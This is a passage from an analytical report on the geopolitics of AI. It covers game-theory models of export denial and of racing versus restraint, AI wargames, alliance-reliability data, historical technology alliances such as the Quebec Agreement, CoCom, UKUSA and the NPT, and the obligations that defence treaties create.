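When the rival's share of substitutes is 0.7, the leader would still gain 3 from continuing the denial, but it would have to pay its allies 6 to keep them in. If that share grows by eight percentage points a year, the allies stay in for five years without side payments and for three more with them.

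Mistrust can break the coalition even before the rival finds any substitutes. An ally that expects the other to sell would give up 6 by staying and get nothing in return, so it should sell too. The outcome is stable if both allies stay or if both sell, and which one occurs depends on what each expects the other to do. Public licensing rules and shared customs data can therefore keep a coalition together without changing anyone's payoff.

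The example leaves out several factors. The rival may retaliate, and if that costs each ally another 2, the allies need help once *r* reaches 0.2 and the coalition fails at 0.56. The leader can threaten its allies instead of paying them. An ally that knows it is indispensable may ask for far more than its losses, and the table shows only the total available to divide. An ally may also doubt that the payments will continue. In practice, defection is usually partial, such as when a firm sells older machines or keeps servicing those it has already sold. Denial also gives the rival a reason to develop substitutes faster.

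Nobody has measured *r* for AI chips, and it is probably much lower for lithography machines than for other tools. The Dutch and Japanese chip controls are structured roughly like the example. CoCom, the Western export-control committee of the Cold War, lasted long enough to show how such a group changes over time.

### Restraint between rivals

The leader in that example wants to keep a technology from its rival, but it might do better if both agreed not to build it. *The Manhattan Trap* argues this from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, which are that the first state with superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. The paper argues that racing is self-defeating if these assumptions hold. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack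 before the project is finished. An advantage that large also implies very rapid progress, since rivals would otherwise keep up, and this leaves little time to work out how to control the system. Anyone who did control it would also have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens.

Secrecy does not solve the leader's problem. A rival that can steal the research keeps pace, so the leader gains nothing, while a rival that cannot steal it has more reason to attack. The likely targets are data centres and chip factories, including Taiwan's. An ally that supplies a racing superpower therefore runs a large risk of entrapment. The paper models only two players and does not discuss this risk.

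The paper concludes that the two states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does but to race if the other races. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would race whatever the other did. The paper's illustrative payoffs are 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0 (the printed table lists the second player's payoff first). With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 11 per cent likely to do the same, so even poor verification would be enough.

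That result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If the payoff were 9, a state would need to be at least 50 per cent confident that its rival would hold back, and at anything above 10 the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. A government that believes it can control superintelligence will assign a high payoff to racing alone. *The Manhattan Trap* itself gives an example in which the United States expects a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it goes ahead, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build the system if it does not. In that case, a state that cares only about its own survival would go ahead.

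Inspection raises a separate difficulty, which the paper takes from Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's work on why arms control is rare. Inspections have to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that they endanger the inspected state. This is easiest when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and plays no part in the economy. *The Manhattan Trap* accepts that AI in general does not meet these conditions but argues that a superintelligence project would, because it would need the very largest data centres. This seems too optimistic, because companies use their largest data centres to train the models they sell. An inspector would have to judge what a training run was for as well as how big it was. The paper also concedes that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites.

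A newer model allows the cost of catastrophe to exceed the value of winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states that each choose between racing and pausing. Racing makes a state faster but carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if that state wins, while pausing carries none. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe costs both states *C*. The chance of winning depends on the gap in capability between the states and on *σ*, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

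Write *q* for the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, *s* for the racer's safety level of 0.85, and *B* for (1 − *s*)/*σ*, the boost from racing. A state then pauses alongside a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ *Wq*(1 − e<sup>−*B*</sup>)/(1 − *s*) − 1,

and pauses even against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ *sWq*(e<sup>*B*</sup> − 1)/(1 − *s*) − 1,

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

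For equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1), these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race (Roussel and colleagues call this Preemption). If it is 1.6 to 8.9 times as bad, they face a trust dilemma like the one above. If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, each state pauses whatever the other does (Safe Harmony).

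A large gap in capability produces a fourth outcome, Subversion. If the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning an even race and *C* is 3, it pauses whatever the follower does, because it is likely to win anyway and doesn't want to risk a catastrophe. The follower races, because the leader's caution gives it a chance to catch up. A unilateral pause by the stronger side would be rational, but it would not lead the weaker side to pause too.

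Two of these parameters are partly within a coalition's control. Sharing the benefits of AI with the loser reduces *W*, and lowering *W* from 1 to 0.7 halves the first threshold to about 0.8. This works only if the loser believes the promise to share, which is again Fearon's commitment problem. Greater uncertainty also helps, because neither state can be confident that a sprint will succeed. Doubling *σ* to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2.

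The 15 per cent risk estimate matters as much as anything else. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more. A government that thought the risk was 1 per cent would need a *C* of 3.8, rather than 1.6, to join a mutual pause. The paper says perceptions are moving towards restraint, and cites open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley summit of 2023 and the safety institutes that governments set up afterwards. Most of this evidence is Western, and two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised some of the letters. There is also contrary evidence, such as the Trump administration's determination, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race.

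In the formulas, two states that both "pause" still finish the race, and one of them wins safely. The model therefore compares a careful race with a careless one, and doesn't show that a state would give up superintelligence altogether. It may still be a fair description of a temporary moratorium, if the time gained makes the technology safe.

Both papers treat the United States and China as the only players. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding players would make restraint harder, as it does in the 2013 model. They also note that governments have elections and internal factions, which no calculation of national interest captures.

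### Putting people in the seats

*Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise by researchers mostly based at Cambridge and Oxford, includes some of those complications. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, usually with eight to 12 participants. Four teams play two states and two technology companies, normally the United States, China and a company from each. Each turn covers two years. Without knowing the others' choices, each team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among possible technologies. Teams may keep some of their research secret. A facilitator then decides what happens. If a team deploys the most advanced kind of AI, a dice roll, weighted by earlier safety work, determines whether it is safe.

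The teams usually formed blocs along national lines. The Chinese government and company acted almost as one player, often sitting together and planning joint moves without being told to. The American government spent the early turns persuading its companies to cooperate, and they often wanted favourable regulation in return. American companies also acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese ones. By the later turns, China had often nationalised its company, while the United States more commonly formed a public-private partnership in which the company kept the final say over deployment.

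Only a few games produced a deal between the blocs to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. The facilitator made cheating harder if the players had put effort into verification, then asked each party in secret whether it would comply. Usually at least one party with significant research capacity defected. Deals rushed through near the end of a game did particularly badly, and the best results came from trust that the players had built over many turns. In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to believe that avoiding such attacks required a guarantee that both political systems would survive, though they doubted that either side could make it binding.

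US elections also disrupted agreements. When a Republican president replaced a Democratic one, the US often broke with earlier commitments in the next turn. This partly reflects how players imagined a Republican president, which varied a lot.

The games can't show much about allies, because no team represented them. In early trials the designers tried other teams, but those without advanced AI research or authority over it had few moves and rarely affected the outcome. This is some evidence that middle powers matter less in the final stages of a race, but it is weak evidence about chokepoints, because a team that could stop the export of lithography machines would have had an important move. Taiwan appeared only as a target. In about a third of the later games, the Chinese team acted against it mainly because of compute and seized the chip factories by force.

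RAND, an American research organisation, runs a series of exercises called "Day After AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the design. Participants face a sudden crisis for US security or the economy that is also a sign of where AI is heading, and someone playing the National Security Advisor leads them through its implications. A second report with the same main title (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers four runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency", in which the players form the top committee of the National Security Council and recommend a response. Because the players all advise the US government, these exercises can show what American officials might ask of allies, but not whether the allies would agree. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics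 of AGI* says it has run hundreds of simulations.

Running such games many times does not make them a forecast. No team in the 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost all of them. The games were not independent samples of the real future, because they all shared the same victory conditions and the same three facilitators, who had also designed the game. The designers had also deliberately made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality. The results therefore do not justify the conclusion that 43 independent samples would support, with 95 per cent confidence, that the chance of a delay is below about 7 per cent. The facilitators filled in a record form for only 17 of the games, so claims about what "usually" or "often" happened rest largely on their memories.

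The players were not typical officials either. Most games took place in Britain, in the United States or online, and in at least 25 games more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Those playing executives still didn't delay, although people with this background might be expected to be more cautious than real executives. But they were playing executives as they imagined them, so the result may only show what people worried about AI believe about company bosses. Similarly, the finding that China took safety at least as seriously as the United States comes mostly from Westerners playing China.

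The games are also not independent of the formal arguments. *The Manhattan Trap* cites *Intelligence Rising* as evidence that the losing side may attack, and players who have read such arguments may act them out. *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the near future of AI, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and may now influence how people play new ones.

Games are better at revealing moves that planners had overlooked. Rich Girven writes that the goal of the RAND exercises is "not prediction but preparedness". In *Intelligence Rising*, players who had done well for hours often discovered near the end that a rival had stolen their model because they had neglected security. One such game is enough to show that a coalition that shares its best models must protect them in every member state. Estimating how often a real coalition would fail to do so would require a different kind of evidence.

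## What earlier technology alliances show

The historical record has an advantage over models and games because it covers real governments that had something to lose. Political scientists have counted how often states kept their promises to fight for one another, which gives a rough idea of how often alliances fail. Archives show in some detail how a handful of technology alliances worked, and these case histories are more useful for explaining why alliances fail.

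### How often allies keep their promises

The earliest counts, in two studies from 1980, found that states had joined their allies' wars only 27 and 23 per cent of the time, according to Storm's *Measuring alliance reliability* (2023), a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. But they did not account for what the allies had promised. Some treaties require only neutrality or consultation, and others apply only to certain enemies. SEATO, an American-led alliance in South-East Asia, obliged the United States to act only against communist aggression, so Washington did not break its SEATO promise by staying out of Pakistan's war with India in 1971.

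Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, compared each state's conduct with the specific terms of its treaty. They found that states kept 74.5 per cent of the commitments that wars triggered between 1816 and 1945. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) extended this approach to 2003 and found that the figure fell to 50 per cent, or 41 per cent for defence pacts alone. The percentages and case counts in Storm's report imply that states honoured defence pacts in 36 of 59 cases before 1945 but in only six of 43 afterwards.

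States may have become less willing to honour their alliances after 1945, but the method of counting probably explains much of the recorded fall in compliance. The data cover only alliances tested by a war between states that caused at least 500 battle deaths within a year. Such wars became rarer while alliances multiplied, so only 19 per cent of the defence pacts active between 1945 and 2003 were tested, against 53 per cent in the earlier period. The data also leave out pacts that deterred every attack. NATO has invoked its mutual-defence clause once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the data exclude this case because the attacker was not a state.

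To count as faithful, an ally also has to fight, which means losing at least 100 soldiers or contributing 1,000 troops. By this measure, the United States did not keep a single defence commitment between 1945 and 2003. Two of its five failures come from the Football War of 1969 between El Salvador and Honduras. Both were American allies, so fighting for one would have meant attacking the other. Another failure is the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, when China shelled Jinmen, an island held by Taiwan. The US Navy escorted supply convoys to the island, and Washington gave Taiwan's pilots its new Sidewinder missiles. Jinmen held out, but the case still counts as a failure. Storm doubts that the treaty required more, because American treaties of this kind only oblige each party to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes".

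A newer estimate lies between the two. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025) finds that over two centuries, allies fulfilled about two thirds of the alliances that a war invoked. It also finds lower reliability after 1945, particularly in alliances with many members, but traces this to a few closely related cases. Two thirds is probably the best single figure for alliances that war has tested. It may be too low for alliances in general, since an enemy is more likely to attack a state whose allies look unreliable.

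Members of an AI coalition would mostly promise to share or withhold goods, so none of these percentages applies to them directly. Granting an export licence is far less of a burden than entering a war, but a government can also refuse one quietly. Research on which commitments fail is more useful. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, found that states were especially likely to break a promise if their power or policymaking process had changed since they signed. Major powers and non-democracies also broke more promises. Mark Nieman and Douglas Gibler, writing for IGCC, a University of California research institute, dispute the finding on democracy and attribute reliability to strategic circumstances and opportunities to renege.

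*Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, by Phillips and Wolford, reports that in 12 of the 26 coalitions that have won wars since 1815, at least two members later fought each other. Their model suggests that a shift in power inside the coalition weakens its members' commitments, while a defeated enemy that is still strong can hold them together. This fits Fearon's argument about commitment problems, and it is a bad sign for an AI coalition whose leader is a major power and expects to grow much stronger.

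### Britain, the United States and the bomb

Britain learned during the Second World War how quickly a technical lead can lose its value. In 1941 British scientists showed that an atomic bomb was feasible, but their government responded coolly when President Roosevelt proposed a joint effort. A year later the American project was overtaking the British one. Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible, warned Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset", and American officials soon began to withhold information.

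Churchill and Roosevelt restored cooperation on the atomic bomb at Quebec in August 1943. The preamble in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) states that pooling brains and resources would produce the bomb sooner, and that building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would be wasteful. The two governments promised never to use the bomb against each other. They also agreed not to use it against anyone else, or pass information about it to others, without each other's consent.

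In return, Churchill had to let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain would get after the war. According to Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, the partners would share research fully, but they would share knowledge of how to build and run large plants only under ad hoc arrangements. Britain would need that knowledge to make its own bombs.

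In September 1944 the two leaders agreed that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments decided to end it. But very few people knew what they had promised. The American copy of the 1944 agreement was lost among Roosevelt's papers, and Britain did not publish the text of the earlier Quebec agreement until 1954, the date of the command paper listed in UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943).

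After the war the United States and Britain disagreed about what their agreements on atomic cooperation covered. In November 1945 President Truman signed a statement in favour of "full and effective cooperation", but when Prime Minister Attlee asked for help with plutonium reactors, Truman answered that the words covered only basic science. American negotiators also objected that they would have to register a new agreement with the United Nations, which was about to discuss international control of atomic energy, and they were uneasy about plutonium plants in a country as exposed to attack as Britain. The talks broke down in the spring of 1946. In August the McMahon Act gave legal force to a cut-off that had already begun, making it illegal to share atomic secrets with any other country. Most members of Congress voted on it without knowing that the Quebec Agreement existed.

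Britain's remaining leverage was uranium. From July 1946 Britain and the United States split new ore equally, so Britain accumulated far more than it could use while the American programme ran short. Arneson lists obtaining the British stockpile among Washington's reasons for reopening talks in late 1947. Under the settlement of January 1948, the United States got most of the ore, and the Quebec Agreement lapsed, including Britain's veto over the use of the bomb. Britain got exchanges of information in nine areas, as far as American law allowed, but Arneson concedes that the United States was less forthcoming than Britain wanted. Britain had given up ore for a promise of information, though it needed American economic aid so badly that it may have had little choice.

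Britain had meanwhile decided to build its own atomic bomb. It tested one in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. That October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which made the US government keener to work with its allies' scientists. In 1958 Congress allowed the exchange of weapon designs with allies that had made "substantial progress" on nuclear weapons, a condition only Britain met. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement that July. It covers classified information on the production and use of nuclear weapons, according to CVCE's *US–UK mutual defence agreement* (1958).

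The new agreement had a much firmer basis at home than the wartime ones. The United Nations' *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy* (1959) records that Britain registered it with the United Nations in March 1959, although the prospect of registration had helped to make the 1946 talks fail. In May the prime minister told the UK Parliament that an amendment would let Britain buy components from the United States, once the amendment had been before Congress for 60 days. IPFM's *US-UK Mutual Defense Agreement (2024)* (2024) includes amendments up to July 2024, the latest of which removed the need for periodic renewal.

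Britain thus regained access after showing that it could manage without it. By then its scientists had designs of their own to offer, and the Americans gave away less by sharing what the British had largely worked out for themselves. A middle power could conclude that having some capability of its own is the best way to become a leader's close partner. But it would not necessarily become independent. Britain has relied on American missiles to carry its submarine warheads since the 1960s.

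### Soviet aid to China

Between 1957 and 1960, the Soviet Union gave China the kind of practical help the United States had refused to Britain, then ended it abruptly. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) attributes each expansion of the aid to Nikita Khrushchev's need for Mao's political support. In 1954, during the struggle to succeed Stalin, Khrushchev agreed to help with peaceful nuclear research. In return, China publicly backed Soviet positions on disarmament, according to the Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations*.

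In June 1957 Khrushchev survived an attempt by party rivals to remove him. Mao supported him within weeks, and later in July Moscow agreed to help China with nuclear weapons and missiles, after long hesitation over earlier requests. Shen and Xia link the agreement to Mao's support. They infer Khrushchev's motive partly from the timing, but their account explains the timing of the policy change better than an older one, which held that he acted out of a romantic belief in world revolution.

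In October 1957, the Soviet Union agreed to supply China with a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment for enriching uranium and sample missiles, and to help design a test site. Chinese sources say more than 1,000 Soviet specialists worked in the nuclear programme, while Russian sources say 640. The specialists had strict orders about what they could teach, and those who lectured on the bomb could describe only a 1951 design. The missile that China received, an improved version of Germany's wartime V-2, had already left Soviet service. Nie Rongzhen, who ran the Chinese programme, concluded that Moscow wanted to stay far ahead.

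The Sino-Soviet alliance ran into trouble when China shelled Jinmen in the summer of 1958. Mao had not consulted Moscow, and Khrushchev began to doubt that he could be trusted with nuclear weapons. This was what Snyder calls the fear of entrapment, and it was worse because the Soviet Union was arming the ally that might drag it into a war. Mao's confidence that China could survive a nuclear war must have added to Khrushchev's doubts. In 1955 Mao's ambassador had told Soviet officials that China could withstand 100 million casualties, according to the Wilson Center. China also failed to hand over a captured Sidewinder missile that Soviet engineers wanted to study.

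By 1959 Khrushchev was secure at home and needed Mao less. In June he refused to send the teaching model, and the last nuclear advisers left in August 1960. Many Chinese projects stalled because designs were incomplete or equipment had not arrived. But Soviet teachers had already helped train a large workforce. One Beijing institute grew from about 60 nuclear physicists to 6,000 staff in two and a half years. China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Shen and Xia conclude that the withdrawal may have slowed China considerably but did not weaken, and perhaps strengthened, Mao's determination to have an independent arsenal.

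### CoCom and the limits of denial

CoCom resembles today's chip controls more closely than either atomic partnership does. The United States and its European allies set it up in 1949 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. It eventually included every NATO member except Iceland, as well as Japan and Australia. CoCom had no founding treaty. Delegates met privately in Paris and kept lists of weapons, atomic goods and dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses. They all had to agree before changing a list or letting a member sell a listed item, and each government then issued its own licences.

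Because decisions had to be unanimous, any member could block another's sale or keep a new technology off the list. The United States usually wanted longer lists than the Europeans, who traded more with the East. A 1951 law gave Washington leverage by allowing it to cut off aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, though it never did so. This leverage weakened as Europe recovered. In 1957 Britain abandoned the stricter rules for trade with China that the group had adopted during the Korean War, and other members followed.

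The worst quarrel came in 1982, over a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. After the Polish government imposed martial law, President Reagan banned American companies from supplying equipment for the pipeline. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to European firms making turbines under American licences. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy objected that the ban interfered with their sovereignty and broke existing contracts. The British and French governments ordered companies to deliver anyway. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November, and the allies agreed to study the security risks of trade with the East.

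The problem was that CoCom had not banned the pipeline equipment. In the earlier numerical example of a denial coalition, all three members valued denial more than the sales they lost. The Europeans, by contrast, did not see this pipeline as a strategic threat, and they wanted both the gas and the jobs. The Foreign Direct Product Rule reaches foreign firms in a similar way to the pipeline controls, but it has worked better so far, partly because the Dutch and Japanese governments share some of the American concern about Chinese chips.

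In the next scandal, companies broke rules their governments had accepted. In the early 1980s a subsidiary of the Japanese firm Toshiba sold machine tools for making submarine propellers to the Soviet navy's suppliers, and the Norwegian state-owned company Kongsberg provided the computer controls. The exporters got licences by describing the machines as simpler ones, and the sales came to light only after an employee of a Japanese trading company wrote to CoCom in 1985. Members of the US Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and in 1988 Congress imposed trade sanctions on the firms. Japan and Norway tightened their export laws. American officials blamed the machines for quieter Soviet submarines, but some of those submarines had become quieter before the machines were in use.

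CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet Union collapsed, and its members dissolved it in March 1994. A looser group, the Wassenaar Arrangement, replaced it two years later. CoCom had lasted 45 years despite smuggling, espionage and constant disputes over the lists. It is uncertain how much it held the Soviet Union back, because central planning also slowed the country's computer industry.

### UKUSA and the value of a steady supply

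In March 1946, while the atomic talks were failing, Britain and the United States signed a secret agreement to share signals intelligence, or information from intercepted communications. They later extended the arrangement, known as UKUSA, to Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and the five countries are now called the Five Eyes. By default, the partners share intercepted material, decrypted messages and the methods used to obtain them, and they may withhold something only as an agreed exception. Neither side may tell outsiders about the arrangement without the other's consent.

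The agreement survived several serious quarrels. The United States opposed the British attack on Egypt in 1956, and in 1973 it briefly withheld some intelligence from Britain. In 1985 it restricted the intelligence it gave New Zealand, whose government had refused to admit nuclear-armed ships, but New Zealand's signals agency kept working within the network. No member left after the 2013 leaks by Edward Snowden, an American contractor, embarrassed them all.

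Within five months, the United States agreed to share signals intelligence with Britain under UKUSA and stopped sharing nuclear information with it under the McMahon Act. A common language, a shared victory and similar political values cannot explain the difference, since they were present in both cases. One explanation is that codebreaking stayed secret, so Congress never debated it. Another is that the United States thought it had a monopoly on the bomb and did not want the bomb to spread.

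Perhaps the most important difference was what Britain could contribute. Its atomic research was valuable until the Americans had absorbed it, but its intercepts went out of date within days or weeks, so the Americans always needed new ones. Many came from listening posts on British or Commonwealth territory. The agencies also divided the world between them and placed staff in each other's offices, which made leaving difficult for everyone. In AI, reports of new cyber-attacks and tests of newly released models also go out of date quickly, so a group that exchanges them may last longer than one whose members make a single large transfer of technology.

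### When rivals cooperated against proliferation

The United States and the Soviet Union worked together for decades to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, while aiming thousands of their own at each other. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a nuclear device before 1967. These five promise not to help others acquire nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept international inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology.

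West Germany was a major obstacle in negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States had proposed a NATO fleet whose members, including West Germany, would share control of its nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union would not sign a treaty that allowed this. The United States dropped the plan, and in August 1967 the two countries submitted identical drafts of the treaty. American allies complained that the United States was making a deal with the Soviet Union at their expense. An AI restraint pact between the United States and China could cause similar fears of abandonment.

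India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, seven exporting countries, including both superpowers, began the meetings that became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France took part although it had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The group works by consensus, and its guidelines are not legally binding. The superpowers also cooperated on particular cases. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States about what looked like a test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert, and pressure from several governments stopped the apparent preparations.

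This cooperation had large gaps. The suppliers did not meet as a full group between 1978 and 1991, while Pakistan bought much of what it needed from European firms. In 2008 the United States, which wanted India as a partner, persuaded the group to make an exception for it. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all have nuclear weapons, though North Korea was once a party to the treaty.

The NPT bargain between the superpowers lasted partly because it restricted other countries far more than it restricted them, and because every new nuclear state would have made both of them less safe. The closest counterpart in AI would be an agreement between the United States and China to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other third parties. Getting them to limit their own models would be harder, and the history of the NPT offers little evidence that they would agree to do so.

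### What the durable cases had in common

Treating Anglo-American nuclear cooperation as two alliances, before and after the cut-off, makes the comparison clearer.

| Case | What partners could keep contributing | Shared concern | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo-American nuclear work under the Quebec Agreement | Little beyond knowledge already shared, then uranium | Germany and Japan, until 1945 | About three years |
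| Anglo-American nuclear work under the 1958 agreement | New designs, materials and test results | The Soviet Union, later Russia | Since 1958 |
| Soviet nuclear aid to China | Political support, which Khrushchev came to need less | The United States, with disagreement over how to confront it | About three years for weapons |
| CoCom | Refusal of export licences | The Soviet bloc | 45 years |
| UKUSA | New intercepts, listening posts | The Soviet Union, later many targets | Since 1946 |
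| NPT and Nuclear Suppliers Group | Export restraint, inspections | New nuclear states | Since 1968 and 1975 |

In each durable case, members kept needing something their partners could still withhold, and they shared a concern that outlasted any single government. CoCom ended when that concern disappeared, although its members could still have withheld their goods. A formal treaty seems to matter less, since neither CoCom nor UKUSA had one. But legislative support matters a great deal when an agreement, like the Quebec Agreement, requires sharing that domestic law may forbid.

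These patterns come from very few cases, all of them famous. Historians write more about alliances that lasted or broke up dramatically than about those that never got going. In 1957 and 1958, for example, France, West Germany and Italy secretly agreed to develop nuclear technology together. They shared a fear of the Soviet Union and doubts about American protection, and each had something to contribute. Charles de Gaulle ended the arrangement soon after he took power in 1958. A shared threat and useful partners were not enough here, and a full list of forgotten projects might contain many more such failures.

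The cases also influenced one another. Britain's exclusion in 1946 encouraged it to build the bomb that got it readmitted in 1958, and the Soviet Union's experience with China probably made it more willing to support the NPT. The table therefore has fewer independent cases than rows. The contrast between codebreaking and atomic research in 1946 is the most persuasive evidence because so much else was the same, but it is only one comparison.

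### How far the nuclear analogy goes

Proposals for AI treaties often cite nuclear precedents, but the comparison is weakest on who owns the technology. Governments ran the wartime bomb project and the codebreaking agencies, so they could start or stop sharing by changing their own policy. Frontier AI models are developed by private companies that sell access worldwide and can lobby against a coalition's rules or evade them. The Toshiba and Kongsberg cases are a better guide to this problem than the Quebec Agreement, because both companies broke rules that their governments had accepted.

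Software also spreads more easily than bomb materials. A bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which inspectors can weigh and seal, whereas a trained model is a file that a thief can copy without the owner noticing. Khrushchev could withhold the teaching model of the bomb from China, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. The analogy works better for hardware. Chip factories and lithography machines, like most enrichment plants, are large, expensive and hard to hide. Finished AI chips fall in between, since they are physical objects but number in the millions.

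Nuclear technology and AI both have civilian uses, which makes them harder to control. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, but inspectors can measure the difference. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, while weapons usually need about 90 per cent. AI has no comparable measure. A model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them or an attacker exploit them. CoCom had a similar difficulty with computers. By the 1980s, ordinary office computers could do what its lists had treated as strategic a few years earlier, so its members had to keep revising the limits.

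AI models also go out of date faster than bomb designs. The 1951 design was still worth teaching to Chinese scientists in 1958, and a weapon based on it could have destroyed a city for decades afterwards. A seven-year-old AI model would be of little use. A leading AI power can therefore share last year's models at less risk than the Soviet Union took with the bomb design. Trained people stay useful for longer, as China found, but in AI only if they can still get compute.

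Finally, a nuclear test is a clear event. Congress in effect used Britain's tests to decide in 1958 that Britain deserved access, and the NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that tested before 1967. AI has no equivalent event, so a coalition that wanted an objective criterion for admitting an ally to its inner circle would have to choose a benchmark score or an amount of compute, and keep raising the threshold as models improved.

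## What existing treaties and agreements oblige states to do

No agreement in force sets a test for admitting an ally to a leading power's AI programme, like the test Congress set for nuclear weapons in 1958. Governments have older defence treaties, export rules and recent technology deals, and only some of these create duties.

A treaty binds its parties under international law, whereas a memorandum of understanding usually states that it does not. But a treaty can require very little. For example, a government that has promised to "encourage" joint research can comply by holding a conference. A state's obligations therefore depend on both whether its promise is binding and what would count as breaking it.

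### American defence treaties

NATO's members agree in Article 5 of the *North Atlantic Treaty* that an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America is an attack on all. Each must then help the victim, but only by taking "such action as it deems necessary", which need not include force. The members must also agree that an armed attack has taken place, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

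NATO's Article 5 would cover a missile strike on ASML's factory in the Netherlands, but not a Chinese ban on selling ASML a metal it needs, however much damage the ban did. The Dutch government could ask for talks under Article 4, which applies whenever a member considers its security threatened, but the other members would only have to consult. Members also agree in Article 2 to "seek to eliminate conflict in their international economic policies", which is too vague to settle a dispute about chips.

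Cyber-attacks are harder to classify, and NATO decides case by case whether one triggers Article 5. Its leaders agreed in 2014 that a cyber-attack could do so, and in 2021 that a series of smaller ones might together amount to an armed attack. If somebody used an AI system to shut down a member's power grid, the other members would have to agree who was responsible and whether the harm was comparable to that of a military attack. Stealing a copy of a frontier model almost certainly falls outside Article 5 because it destroys nothing and injures nobody, even though the loss might matter more than a bombed factory.

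The American treaties with Japan (1960), South Korea (1953) and Australia and New Zealand (ANZUS, 1951) have weaker wording. Each party declares that an attack on the other would endanger its own peace and safety, and that it would act to meet the danger under its constitutional processes. The United States has extended two of these treaties to cyberspace by joint statement. In 2011 it and Australia agreed to consult after a serious cyber-attack, and in 2019 it and Japan agreed that a cyber-attack could count as an armed attack.

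The treaties also cover different places. Japan's treaty applies only to attacks on territory that Japan administers, so Japan would not have to help if China attacked the American island of Guam. South Korea's treaty covers South Korean and American territory in the Pacific, and ANZUS also covers ships and aircraft there. Article 6 of the North Atlantic Treaty leaves out Guam and Hawaii.

None of these treaties covers Taiwan, which makes almost every leading AI chip. The United States had a defence treaty with Taiwan until the start of 1980. President Carter ended it by giving the required year's notice without asking the Senate, and the Supreme Court declined to stop him. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, an American law, makes it US policy to supply Taiwan with defensive arms but does not require the United States to fight for it. If the United States did fight, a Chinese attack on American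 ships would trigger ANZUS, and an attack on American bases in Japan would trigger the Japanese treaty. The treaties, applied as written, could therefore draw Australia and Japan into a war over chip factories that no treaty obliges the United States to defend, which is the entrapment that Snyder described.

Defence treaties help even less in a dispute between allies. In July 2019, during a quarrel over compensation for wartime forced labour, Japan tightened its export rules on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. Both countries had defence treaties with the United States, but neither treaty obliged Washington to intervene or provided a procedure for settling the dispute. South Korea complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) and threatened to end an agreement to share military intelligence with Japan. The two governments did not settle the dispute until 2023. No defence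 treaty obliged the United States to exempt its allies from the export-control shutdown of June 2026, either.

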